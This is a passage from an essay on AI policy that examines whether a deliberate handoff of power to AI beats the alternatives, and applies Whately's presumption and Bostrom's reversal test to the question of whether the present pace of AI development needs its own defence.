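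The claim that a handoff only has to beat the alternative also depends on which alternative he means. In the earlier example, AI as companies now build it scores 8 and a future without AI scores 6, but beating 6 is a poor reason to choose it over a future that scores 15. Humans who kept the final decision, took advice from wise AIs and gave digital minds legal protection might do much better than the careless humans he expects. He doubts that people would listen to such advice. He may be right, but then the same people who ignore good moral advice would have to choose the right AIs and hand over power at the right time.

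His own conditions place a heavy burden on anyone who wants a handoff now, because he says current AIs do not yet have consistent and stable preferences. Unlike the Statement's signatories, he worries that short-term efforts to prevent a handoff could stop it from ever happening.

### Why the present pace needs a defence too

Whately's rule favours existing institutions, but in the dispute over AI it is no longer obvious which side is defending them. If a parliament passes no new law this year, the world will not stay as it is, because companies will train more powerful systems. They have already raised the money and begun to build the data centres. If the status quo means the course the world is already on, it now includes rapid AI development. Bostrom takes this course for granted when he calculates that launching several years before the default date would be best, just as the people who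 want to slow it down do.

So supporters of rapid development can't win by pointing out that their opponents have failed to prove their case. If neither side has proved its case, Whately's presumption favors the supporters if it applies to what companies are doing now, and their opponents if it applies to the human institutions those companies might displace. Whately didn't have to choose between the two, because he wrote for debates in which leaving an institution alone would preserve it.

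The reversal test gives the same result. The present pace of AI development comes from competition among companies, the supply of chips and investors' willingness to pay for them, and none of these was likely to produce the pace that is best for humanity. Anyone who thinks that both a faster and a slower pace would be worse needs to explain why this one is right. Bostrom doesn't need to, because in many of his scenarios he would go faster at first and then pause, and neither do supporters of the 2026 proposals for slowing development. People who oppose any change of pace because they think technology should be left to take its natural course have the most to explain.
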